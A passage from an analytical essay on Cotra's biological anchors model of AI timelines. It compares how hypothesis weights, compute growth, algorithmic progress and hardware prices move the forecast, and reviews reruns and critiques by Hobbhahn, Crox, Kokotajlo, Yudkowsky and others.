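The three cases here differ in how fast effective compute grows. In the slowest, it grows by 0.27 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, because the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, the requirement halves every 2 years and spending stays flat. This is roughly what happens in Cotra's model after spending reaches its ceiling. In the middle case, effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 OOM, and in the fastest it grows 10.7-fold, or 1.03 OOM. Astral Codex Ten cites 3.6 as the recent growth of computing power alone and 10.7 as the figure with better algorithms included.

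| Change in the requirement | Size | At 0.27 OOM a year | At 0.56 OOM a year | At 1.03 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Lifetime median to the Evolution median | 13 OOM | 48 years | 23 years | 13 years |
| One third on Long Horizon or cheaper | 4.7 OOM | 17 years | 8 years | 4.5 years |
| One standard deviation between hypotheses | 3.5 OOM | 13 years | 6 years | 3.4 years |
| All Long Horizon weight to Short Horizon | 1.4 OOM | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
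| Unassigned weight from 10% to 25% | 1.4 OOM | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Medium Horizon at 20% instead of 30% | 0.55 OOM | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |

The same disagreement about weights produces a gap between forecast dates that is almost four times as large in the slowest case as in the fastest. Two people who disagree by one standard deviation expect TAI in different decades in the slow case but just over three years apart in the fast case, even though they disagree just as much about what TAI requires.

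The growth rate, a shared parameter, therefore determines how many years a change in the weights moves the forecast. This is also why an argument about horizon length could seem central in 2020 and much less important a few years later. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that differences between the horizon anchors hardly matter over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude (OOM). The gap from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to a median of 10³⁵ is indeed 12 OOM, but the Short and Long Horizon medians are 7 OOM apart, more than half of that. The differences seem small in years because growth has been fast and because Cotra's weights gave neither hypothesis a dominant share.

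Faster growth also shortens the whole wait, so the weights matter just as much in proportion. Moving all the Long Horizon weight to Short Horizon removes 1.4 of the 12 OOM, or about 12% of the wait, at any constant growth rate. A planner who needs to know whether three or six years remain might still care about the weights even when growth is fast.

If effective compute starts at 10²³ FLOP and the median requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP, the wait is about 22 years when effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and 12 years when it grows 10.7-fold. To get a 12-year wait at the slower rate, a forecaster would have to lower the median requirement to 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP. In the simplified mixture, that means putting 58% of the weight on Lifetime, 32% on Short Horizon and none on the other four hypotheses. A forecaster could easily have underestimated growth by that much, but hardly anyone who started from Cotra's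 evidence would have chosen those weights.

Uncertainty about the growth rate, g, also widens the spread in waiting times. The standard deviation between hypotheses is 3.5 OOM, about 29% of the 12 OOM gap, so to a first approximation, being unsure of g by a factor of 1.3 in either direction adds as much to the spread as the differences between hypotheses do. A factor of about 1.5 adds as much as the entire requirements distribution, including the uncertainty within each hypothesis. The middle and fast cases differ by a factor of 1.85. Cotra's curve leaves out uncertainty about g, which makes the weights look more important relative to the growth rate than they were.

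Other shared parameters change the requirement itself. If the brain's synapses do ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed, the medians of all six hypotheses rise. With her weights, the mean requirement then rises by 1.6 OOM, a larger change than the 1.2 OOM drop from moving all the Long Horizon weight to Short Horizon. A forecaster could offset the higher mean by giving more weight to the hypotheses that require less compute, but having underestimated the brain's computation is not a reason to do so.

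## What happened when others changed the inputs

Several people have rerun Cotra's model, or a successor to it, with different numbers. Each rerun is a rough experiment, and its value depends on which inputs the person changed. If someone changes the weights and the growth rates together, readers can't tell from the result which change moved the date.

### Weights and parameters together

Cotra ran the first alternatives herself. Her conservative version reaches 50% probability in about 2090 and her aggressive version in about 2040, compared with 2052 for her best guess. Both change several inputs at once. In the conservative version, the most expensive training run of 2025 costs $300 million instead of $1 billion. That difference alone would hardly affect the median. If spending still doubled every two years, it would reach its ceiling around 2046 instead of 2042 and match the best-guess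 version from then on. The delay to 2090 must come from slower growth, higher requirements or both.

The best-guess curve rises from 50% in 2052 to 75% in about 2085. In the simplified mixture, those percentages correspond to requirements of 10³⁵·⁰ and 10³⁹·¹ FLOP, so each extra OOM in that range adds about eight years, because prices and algorithms are also approaching their limits by then. A forecaster who wanted a median of 2090 and changed only the requirement would have to raise it by somewhat more than 4 OOM, which is about the effect of cutting the combined weight on Long Horizon and all hypotheses with lower requirements from 80% to one third. A median of 2040 would require lowering it by only about 1.5 OOM, roughly the effect of moving all the Long Horizon weight to Short Horizon. But changes to growth rates could produce the same two dates, so the cause can't be identified from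 the medians alone. Cotra attached no probability to the range between the two dates, so they aren't the ends of a confidence interval.

Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 revision gives more to work with because he published his inputs next to hers. He first collected his disagreements with the report and then entered them in her model, changing as few parameters as he could. He produced a best guess, an aggressive version and an "independent impression" that represents his own overall view:

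| Input or result | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, independent impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Model size relative to the brain | +1 OOM | −0.5 OOM | −1 OOM | −0.2 OOM |
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
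| Short Horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium Horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long Horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% point | 2032 | 2025 | Before 2025 | 2028 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75% point | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

Each set of weights sums to 90%, so Hobbhahn kept Cotra's unassigned 10%. His best guess lowers the mean requirement from 10³⁴·⁶ to 10³³·⁷ FLOP if the medians of the six hypotheses stay where Cotra put them. More than half of this drop comes from the smaller Evolution weight. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he cut that weight because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. His aggressive weights lower the mean by about 2 orders of magnitude.

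Hobbhahn's change to model size has a larger effect. Cotra assumed a model ten times larger than the brain, while his best guess is about a third of the brain's size, a difference of 1.5 OOM. Under the neural network hypotheses, training compute grows as the 1.8th power of model size, so their medians fall by 2.7 OOM. The Genome median falls by only 1.5 OOM because its parameter count is fixed, and the Lifetime and Evolution medians stay the same.

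The simplified mixture makes it possible to enter his best-guess changes one at a time. The dates below use Cotra's trends without the gradual flattening and apply her Medium Horizon rate of algorithmic progress, with its limit of 3 orders of magnitude, to every hypothesis. They are therefore a few years earlier than the published dates.

| Inputs taken from Hobbhahn | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Affordable in |
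|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁵·⁰ FLOP | 2048 |
| Weights | 10³⁴·⁴ FLOP | 2043 |
| Model size | 10³²·⁶ FLOP | 2037–38 |
| Weights and model size | 10³¹·⁸ FLOP | 2035–36 |
| Weights, model size, algorithms and prices | 10³¹·⁸ FLOP | 2034 |

Changing only the weights brings the date forward by about five years, and adopting only the smaller model brings it forward by about ten. After the switch to the smaller model, the new weights bring the date forward by only two more years. Spending, prices and algorithms all improve quickly in the 2030s, so an OOM takes little more than two years then, but much longer in the 2040s. The effect of the weights therefore depends on the order of the changes, and there is no single correct way to divide the total shift between the two. In either order, though, model size matters more than the weights.

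Hobbhahn asked readers to ignore the weights in his independent impression. He had adjusted them to account for events the model has no input for, such as wars, pandemics and economic disruption, and he thought only the final distribution was meaningful. This is a reasonable way to get a distribution one believes in, but the weights are then no longer the probabilities of the hypotheses. A pandemic could delay TAI by years without making it more likely that training needs feedback that arrives after months instead of hours. By December 2023 he thought even his aggressive version was too slow, and his own median was 2030 or earlier.

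Small errors in copying the inputs can matter almost as much as a deliberate revision. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives Short Horizon 15% and Long Horizon 20%, the reverse of the weights in Hobbhahn's table. In the simplified mixture, this swap raises the median by about 0.5 OOM, while Hobbhahn's changes to the weights together lower it by 0.7.

### Shared parameters with the weights held fixed

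Some reruns keep the original weights. One followed DeepMind's 2022 finding that language models should train on much more data than developers had been using. In a replica of Cotra's neural network calculation, a model with a trillion parameters needed about 10¹¹·² data points. DeepMind recommended about 10¹³·³, or 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) more, and the exponent α also rose from 0.8 to 1. Together these changes raised the median requirement by about 2.5 OOM. The 5th percentile rose by about 2 OOM and the 95th by about 3.5, so the distribution also widened.

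In the discussion of nostalgebraist's post, Jacob Hilton estimated that the change in the exponent would delay TAI by a few years, to the extent that one puts weight on the neural network hypotheses. Cotra's weights give those hypotheses 65 of the 90 assigned points, so raising their medians by 2.5 OOM raises the overall mean by 1.8 OOM. Hobbhahn's best-guess weights give them 76 points, so the mean rises by 2.1 OOM. Another commenter replied that the finding also had an opposite effect, because if developers had been training their models inefficiently, they could now reach any given level of performance with less computation than they had expected. This commenter guessed that timelines should get shorter overall.

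The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test of the affordability inputs. Its 2022 tournament on existential risk brought together 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions) and 89 were experts on related subjects. Three of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model:

- The lowest price of a given amount of computing power in 2024, 2030 and 2050.
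- The computing cost of the largest AI experiment in the same three years.
- The improvement in the efficiency of training image classifiers by 2024 and 2030.

Hadshar and the Institute converted the median answers into starting values and growth rates and entered them in Cotra's spreadsheet. They left the computation requirement unchanged, keeping her six distributions and her weights. With the superforecasters' numbers, the model gives a 35% probability that the computation for TAI will be affordable by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's inputs give about 46% by 2050. The median moves from about 2050 to about 2090, as late as in her conservative version.

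Spending accounts for more of this delay than any other input. The tournament's median forecast for the largest training run of 2030 was about $100 million, while Cotra's trend gives $5.7 billion. At the same price of computing, that is a difference of 1.8 orders of magnitude in compute for 2030, and the gap widens afterward because the forecasters also expected spending to grow more slowly. They expected the price of computing to fall more slowly too.

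Epoch estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, which was already more than the tournament's median forecast for 2024. Hadshar found it striking that the forecasters had done worse than Cotra, even though they answered later and about an earlier date. The rerun is therefore poor evidence about when TAI will arrive, and it doesn't represent the forecasters' own timelines either. It is still good evidence about the model, because it shows that a different view of spending moves the model's median by forty years.

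Hadshar later combined the two sets of inputs according to which seemed more plausible. In this version the largest run of 2025 costs $650 million, spending doubles every three years, and the requirement halves every 1.3 to 2.3 years. The probability by 2050 is 53%, slightly above Cotra's figure. With the weights held fixed, different assumptions about affordability give probabilities by 2050 ranging from well under 35% to 53%.

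In the tournament rerun, the Institute's main analysis left out Cotra's allowance for slower algorithmic progress on TAI than on image classifiers. When the Institute added a rough allowance as a check, the results changed surprisingly little. This is probably because Cotra's model also limits the total gain from algorithms, so the speed of progress no longer matters once they reach that limit.

### Algorithmic progress as the main error

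This limit complicates the best-known explanation of the error in Cotra's forecast. In his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that the main error was the rate of algorithmic progress. He wrote that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

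He traces the error to Hernandez and Brown's measurement on image classifiers, the main basis of Cotra's estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones. Hernandez and Brown measured progress on an easy task, matching a classifier from 2012, whereas advancing the frontier of AI is a hard one. Cotra then lowered the rate, although she had acknowledged that others might raise it.

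The figure of 3.6 needs some care. In the same retrospective it is also the measured growth in computing power alone, before any gain from algorithms. John Crox, whose 2025 update of Davidson's model supplied Alexander's data, puts the growth in the original version of that model at about 2.5-fold. Cotra's trends from 2025 onward give about 2.6-fold, though she expected much faster growth in spending before then. The table compares these later trends with the measured rates:

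| Source of growth | Cotra's trend from 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.27 OOM a year | 0.56 OOM a year |
| Algorithms | 0.15 OOM a year | 0.48 OOM a year |
| Effective compute | 0.42 OOM a year | 1.03 OOM a year |

Algorithms account for slightly more than half of the gap. That supports Alexander's choice of algorithms as the largest single error in growth, but computing power accounts for nearly as much.

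Alexander adds that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. He is right about how much algorithms mattered, but in Cotra's model the correction has this effect only if one also removes the limit on total algorithmic improvement, which he doesn't mention. Under the Medium Horizon hypothesis, that limit is 3 OOM. Algorithms would reach it in 2026 at the measured rate and by 2040 at Cotra's rate. Both dates come before the median of 2048 in the simplified calculation, so the faster rate doesn't change the median. Without the limit, the faster rate moves the median to 2033.

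*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes both parts of his explanation. It compares the cancelling anchors to an economist's growth forecast that includes the return of Christ at one end and the arrival of helpful aliens at the other. Even if the two cancel, a prime minister would still doubt everything in between. This is a fair reason to distrust the process that produced the anchors, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the median.

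The same post attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a question. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, part of the error doesn't come from any of Cotra's inputs, because her model counts only training compute. One commenter replied that adding test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long.

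### Separating growth from the requirement

Astral Codex Ten supports its diagnosis with Crox's result. It reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox enters the growth rates Epoch measured. But Crox also changed the requirement.

Davidson's model includes the help that AI gives to AI research, and it has a single requirement where Cotra has six weighted hypotheses. It forecasts full economic automation, the point at which AI could do every task that people were doing in 2020. In the original version this takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox replaced that number with an estimate based on existing systems, in three steps:

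1. The best systems of 2024 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute.
2. They could automate perhaps 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development.
3. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation takes 6 OOM. Starting from 2.5%, a little over 5 OOM remain.

The result is about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly 4 OOM below Davidson's figure. Crox reported what happens with each change separately and with both together:

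| | Davidson's growth rates | Epoch's growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP** | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| **Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP** | 2032 | Late 2028 |

This is the best-designed of the reruns because it covers all four combinations of growth and requirement. Faster growth brings the date forward by about five years if the requirement is high and about three if it is low. Lowering the requirement brings it forward by eight years with slow growth and six with fast growth. Crox credited growth with about half of the total change, but by these figures the requirement mattered more, and growth's share is closer to 40%.

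The 2030 date that Alexander cites is the mean of three further scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. These scenarios vary the requirement as well as growth. With Epoch's growth rates and Davidson's requirement, the model gives late 2034, so growth alone doesn't explain the 2030 date.

Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. With Davidson's gap of 6 OOM, this range puts the requirement between about 3 × 10³¹ and 10³³ FLOP. At Epoch's rate of growth, the two ends are less than a year and a half apart, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact percentage. It depends more on the gap, which Davidson estimated by judgement. Widening the gap from 6 to 8 OOM, as Crox did in the conservative scenario, raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP.

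None of this shows that Cotra's weights were wrong. Crox lowered a single number using evidence about systems that didn't exist in 2020, and a high requirement in Cotra's model could equally come from the weights or from an assumption that several hypotheses share. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on Alexander's blog, describes a possible error in a shared assumption, which a reader named David Schneider-Joseph had pointed out. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 2.5 OOM less efficient than the brain, give or take 1 OOM, based partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

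Algorithms improve, so the same answer can't be right for all three years. If 2.5 OOM was correct for 2000, twenty years of progress at Cotra's rates had reduced the requirement by another 1.7 to 3 OOM by 2020. If it was correct for 2040, her estimate was too optimistic by a similar amount. Either error would exceed the 0.7 OOM by which Hobbhahn's best-guess weights lower the median.

### What a test of the weights would need

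Kokotajlo has long held that the requirements distribution matters more than anything else in the model. In response to the tournament rerun, he said that if he kept all of Cotra's other inputs but used a requirements distribution he found reasonable, the median would be around 2030. He considered the differences over prices, spending and algorithms minor. Hadshar replied that this holds only for someone who shares his view of the requirement, since the tournament's inputs move the median by forty years under Cotra's distribution. Another participant pointed out that the tournament's inputs would considerably delay even Kokotajlo's date, because they leave spending almost flat.

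The analyses disagree because they start from different compute requirements. Differences in growth have little time to build up if developers can meet the requirement within a few years, but if it is 10 orders of magnitude away, small differences in annual growth shift the forecast by decades.

Kokotajlo's median of 2030 comes closest to testing the requirement in Cotra's own model, but he didn't publish the distribution behind it. To reach 2030 by changing only the weights, he would have needed extreme ones. On Cotra's trends, effective compute reaches about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. For the simplified mixture to have a median that low, Lifetime would need a weight of about 72% and Short Horizon the remaining 18%. Cotra gave Lifetime 5%, and even Hobbhahn's aggressive version gives it only 16%. It seems more likely that Kokotajlo also moved the curves. He later recalled going through the spreadsheet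 and adjusting each parameter until it seemed right to him, which would make his result another case of several changes at once.

The reruns therefore give good evidence that shared parameters can move the forecast by decades while the weights stay fixed, as in the tournament. They also show that the requirement mattered alongside growth, as in Crox's four combinations. But none of them changes only the weights. The simplified calculation suggests that Hobbhahn's best-guess weights move the forecast by about five years, a figure that depends on how modestly he changed the weights as well as on how the model responds. A clean test would take sets of weights that several informed people would defend, enter each in Cotra's spreadsheet with every other input left at its 2020 value, and compare the resulting dates.

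## Objections that reweighting cannot answer

Even a clean test of the weights would depend on the assumption that some mixture of the six hypotheses is roughly right. Reweighting changes only wᵢ in Cotra's weighted sum, Σᵢ wᵢ × P(Rᵢ ≤ C). Several critics have disputed all the requirements Rᵢ at once, or the affordable computation C, which is the same in all six terms. If they are right, better weights won't fix the forecast.

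### Whether biology is evidence at all

The best-known objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an invented dialogue between himself, earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. He starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations per second. In the dialogue, Moravec expects supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to follow. Such supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

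Cotra could answer that Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a mind and left out the training. Yudkowsky thinks this correction misses the deeper mistake. His argument has four steps:

1. How much of a resource a machine needs depends on how the machine works.
2. The first AGI will work very differently from a brain, and its developers will look for designs very differently from natural selection.
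3. The computation used by brains or by evolution is therefore almost no evidence about what AGI will need.
4. Combining several estimates that carry almost no information gives another estimate that carries almost none.

Yudkowsky supports the first three steps with a comparison to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. That forecast is obviously absurd because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks compute-based forecasts look reasonable only because people don't know how brains or future AI systems use computation.

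Step 4 concerns the mixture itself. Yudkowsky writes, "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you". His example is an old joke of his, that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Someone could estimate today's threshold in three ways, put wide margins around each estimate and combine them, and the resulting date would still be worthless.

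Scott Alexander gives a similar example on Astral Codex Ten. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space, and notices that the Moon already does so. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and the scientist takes the Moon to be 350,000 metres across. If ships double in length every 18 years, they will be as big as the Moon in 2052. Alexander chose the numbers to land on Cotra's median, but the example also shows why the anchor is bad, since size isn't what gets a ship into space.

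Computation is more likely to be the right quantity than length or watts. In the discussion below the dialogue, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that more computation had repeatedly improved AI, both directly and by letting researchers run more experiments. It had also grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. Building longer ships, by contrast, did not bring them any closer to space. This is a good reason to forecast with computation, but a weaker reason to use the brain to estimate how much computation is enough.

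Moravec's forecast, Yudkowsky's main historical case, also doesn't clearly count against biological anchors. Other readers found a section in Moravec's book titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. He expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to catch up by 2030. If he meant that human-level AI would come with cheap machines, his biological anchor produced a date that many forecasters now consider plausible, though one good guess doesn't validate the method.

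He also finds it suspicious that Cotra's median was thirty years away. According to a generalisation he credits to Charles Platt, forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years in the future. He implies that Cotra adjusted uncertain inputs until the answer sounded reasonable, perhaps without noticing. The weights are among those inputs, so reweighting can't remove the suspicion. But the evidence for the pattern is thin. Of the three earlier forecasts Alexander checks, two were for 22 years ahead. The third was for thirty, but its author knew of Platt's remark and may have been joking.

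### A change of method

Yudkowsky's second argument is that if TAI is still decades away, researchers will probably change methods again before they reach it, and Cotra's estimates of parameters and training signals may not apply to the new design. This would matter even if the brain were a fair guide to the computing power needed to train a neural network. AI researchers look for the method that needs the fewest resources, and they have changed methods several times. They once wrote chess programs that searched through possible moves and needed little or no training. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody knew how to use the same computing power to build one much better model. Large networks with enormous training runs came later.

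Cotra models better algorithms only as a steady reduction in the computation required. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, her halving times imply that methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. That would mean someone with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times the computing power could have reproduced any AI result of 2021, including professional-level play at Go, and he thinks this is plainly false.

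A commenter on the dialogue described experiments with chess programs that partly support both sides. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner. But the old algorithms could hardly reach the standard of 2015 however much computation they had. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each algorithm improves with more computation only up to a point, and that a new algorithm mainly raises that point. An efficiency multiplier therefore works well for a level of performance that old methods could already reach. It is least reliable for TAI, where Cotra most needs it, because no method had reached that level.

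Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes much of this. He writes that TAI almost certainly won't be built the way the model pictures it, with one huge run of trial and error on long tasks. He expects narrow systems to become gradually broader as they attract money, data and attention. For him, the calculation is useful because it shows when even a very wasteful method would become affordable. By then, developers would probably have found that method or a cheaper one. He uses it to set limits on what he considers a reasonable forecast:

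| TAI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Probabilities he finds understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

The exact weights matter much less for this purpose. For example, raising Cotra's unassigned weight from 10% to 25% gives a 65% chance of TAI by 2100, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. His probabilities also don't come directly from the model. He would feel "mild surprise" if TAI failed to arrive by 2060, which he would normally translate into a 60–65% chance that it arrives by then. He lowered this to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict such a large change.

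But a wasteful method sets an upper limit on the computation TAI needs only if the method would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and expected a network of GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. He has the Open Philanthropy character object that if the method might fail completely, TAI could need more computation than Cotra thought, so Yudkowsky can't also say that her dates are predictably too late. He accepts this and holds only that we can learn very little from the biological estimate, while believing for other reasons that TAI will come sooner.

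A new method could also need more computation than the old one. Alexander notes that deep learning needs far more than Moravec imagined. Yudkowsky replies that knowledge accumulates, so over time developers should move away from blind search like evolution's and toward the efficiency of a single brain. Unlike the rest of his critique, this reply could be represented in Cotra's model by gradually moving weight from Evolution toward Lifetime.

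In February 2026, Alexander concluded on Astral Codex Ten that the kind of break Yudkowsky predicted had not happened. He found only two bends in recent AI trends. One, around 2010, was already in Cotra's data. The other came in 2024 with test-time compute, and he thought it too small to count as a new paradigm. Progress had otherwise stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra had expected.

This verdict supports Cotra's choice of what to measure, but it hardly refutes Yudkowsky. He had allowed that AGI might arrive in the 2020s by methods that researchers already knew. He claimed that if existing methods needed until 2050, somebody would find better ones first. Alexander reads him as arguing that timelines would be shorter than Cotra's either because deep learning succeeded early or because something replaced it. So far the first has happened. His prediction that GPT-3's design would soon stop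 improving looks worse, although later systems differ enough from GPT-3 that nobody has tested exactly what he described.

### Estimates or ceilings

Kokotajlo accepts Cotra's framework but thinks she misread two of her own anchors. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue, he called the Long Horizon and Medium Horizon requirements soft upper bounds, meaning amounts of computation that would very probably be enough, although much less might do. Cotra centred her curves on these amounts, so half of each curve's probability lies above what Kokotajlo considers a soft upper bound.

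In the simplified mixture, each curve has a standard deviation of 3 OOM. If the Medium and Long Horizon medians are really 90th percentiles, both curves move down by 3.8 OOM. The median of the whole mixture then falls by about 2.3 OOM, from 10³⁵·⁰ to about 10³²·⁷ FLOP, even though every weight stays the same. Moving all the Long Horizon weight to Short Horizon would lower the original median by only 1.4 OOM.

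His reason for thinking so is in Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). Cotra begins with an imagined system and asks how much computation it needs. Kokotajlo begins with the computation and asks what people could do with it. He imagines that in 2016 every computer became a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. A project that used 10²³ FLOP in our world could then use 10³⁵, which is roughly Cotra's median requirement. He proposes five projects for the following years:

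- A brain-sized successor to AlphaStar that learns 30,000 video games and also predicts text, images and video. The games would take about a tenth of the available computation.
- A language model far larger than GPT-3 that breaks tasks into parts, calls copies of itself to do them, and improves through selection among thousands of such arrangements.
- A simulated world in which creatures evolve under strong selection for intelligence. Cotra's Evolution estimate is 10⁴¹ FLOP, so this would have to be a million times more efficient than nature.
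- Automated engineering, in which programs generate and test huge numbers of designs in detailed simulations.
- Simulated brains, based on a rough scan of a human one, which a search procedure adjusts until they learn useful behaviour.

Kokotajlo argues that these are separate lines of research, that each has a good chance of producing TAI, and that only one needs to succeed. He puts the probability of TAI by the end of 2020 in this scenario at 90%, and says it would be 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%.

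If the five projects were independent and equally promising, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

**1 − (1 − p)⁵**

where p is the chance for each. Cotra's 50% corresponds to a p of only 13%, and Kokotajlo's 90% to 37%. That makes 50% look low, but the projects aren't independent. If there is a 30% chance that all of them lack something essential, the total can't exceed 70%, however promising each one looks. Kokotajlo later listed ways the projects could fail. He gave a 20% chance that larger models would soon stop improving at the expected rate, which he thought would probably defeat the first two projects but leave the others largely unaffected.

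Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, challenged the brain simulation project with a much smaller case, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Running Kokotajlo's procedure on it, with 100 generations of 100 simulated brains living for a day each, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost about $3. Shah asked why nobody had produced a working worm this way. Kokotajlo answered that individual worm neurons may be harder to imitate because a worm's genes can specify each one separately. Shah replied that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost only to $300. Kokotajlo had already rated this project the least promising of the five, though still more likely than not to work. He admitted that he didn't know the worm research well enough to settle the question.

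Shah objected more broadly that people rarely design things much better than evolution does, and that the human brain took a lot of compute to produce, so reproducing it with 2020 methods could take more than 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute. Kokotajlo had also mostly described how the projects would train their systems and left readers to judge what those systems could do. Readers who answered his poll largely agreed with him, which surprised him, but people who choose to read and answer such a post are a poor sample.

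Putting Kokotajlo's view into Cotra's model would take more than new weights. In the simplified mixture, 10% of the weight stays unassigned, and even moving the other 90% to Lifetime gives only an 89% chance that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough, so an answer of 90% is impossible. An answer of 80% is just possible, for example with 84% on Short Horizon and 6% on Medium Horizon, but nobody has proposed similar weights. Kokotajlo instead scaled up the part of Cotra's curve below 10³⁵ FLOP until it held 80% of the probability. The 30% point, shortly after 2040, became the 48% point, so the median moved about ten years earlier.

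Cotra defined each weight by the smallest amount of computation that would be enough, so the weight on Medium Horizon already excludes the cases where much less would do. She and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely those cases are, and the later evidence favours him. Crox's estimate for full automation, about 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms, is well below 10³⁵, although it too extrapolates from systems that could automate only a small share of the work.

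### One forecast of hardware

The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the model's treatment of C rather than to the requirements. According to Astral Codex Ten, he regarded Cotra's whole model as a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Strictly, Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but people often use the name for the steady fall in the price of computing. If the price falls for long enough, developers can afford any of the requirements, even a simulation of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, but if it stops falling, they may never afford most of them. All six hypotheses depend on this same hardware forecast, so they are not six separate reasons to expect TAI this century.

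Holding prices fixed in the simplified mixture gives an idea of the size of the problem. By 2100 the most expensive training run would cost about $2 trillion on Cotra's assumptions. The table keeps that budget, her weights and her full allowance for better algorithms, and changes only the price of computing:

| Price of computing | FLOP within reach in 2100 | Probability that TAI is affordable by 2100 |
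|---|---|---|
| Falls to Cotra's limit | 2 × 10³⁶ | 80% |
| Stops falling in 2040 | 5 × 10³¹ | 48% |
| Stops falling in 2025 | 8 × 10²⁹ | 32% |

The first row agrees with Cotra's result of almost 80%. In the last row, the chance under Medium Horizon alone drops from 95% to 30%, and under Long Horizon from 78% to 9%. To get back to 80%, a forecaster would have to put nearly all the assigned weight on Lifetime.

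Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that a model can still be useful if we accept them. This is true, but the meteor comparison makes the assumption sound safer than it was. A slowdown in hardware was a serious possibility in 2020, and Cotra expected one herself. According to Kokotajlo's comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, her halving time for prices was a year longer than the historical average of about 1.5 years. But her model assigns no probability to prices ceasing to fall altogether.

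Alexander's other, stronger reply is that AI now seems likely to reach the threshold before hardware progress ends, in which case the late part of the trend hardly matters. The objection was always weaker for early dates, because Cotra's forecast has budgets growing by 1.5 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2035 and the computation a dollar buys by only 1.2. Nostalgebraist's criticism therefore applies mainly to her probabilities for the second half of the century. He also complained that she had spent her time on the wrong inputs, citing her brief treatment of algorithmic progress, and this turned out to be the more important point.

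### How much weight the framework deserves

A forecaster who takes these objections seriously can treat Cotra's whole model as one component of a larger mixture:

**P(TAI by year t) = v × P(t | the framework) + (1 − v) × P(t | everything else)**

Here v is the probability that the framework is a sound guide. Cotra's unassigned 10% can't serve as 1 − v, because it covers only compute requirements too high for any of the six hypotheses. It leaves out the possibility that the framework is wrong and TAI comes sooner.

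The mixture formula requires a second forecast, and doubting the first doesn't provide one. Hobbhahn's "independent impression", which allowed for disruptions outside the model, gave a date five years later than his best-guess run. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected advanced AI later than Cotra's model predicted when Hadshar used their answers as inputs. Yudkowsky doubted the model too, but he expected AGI sooner.

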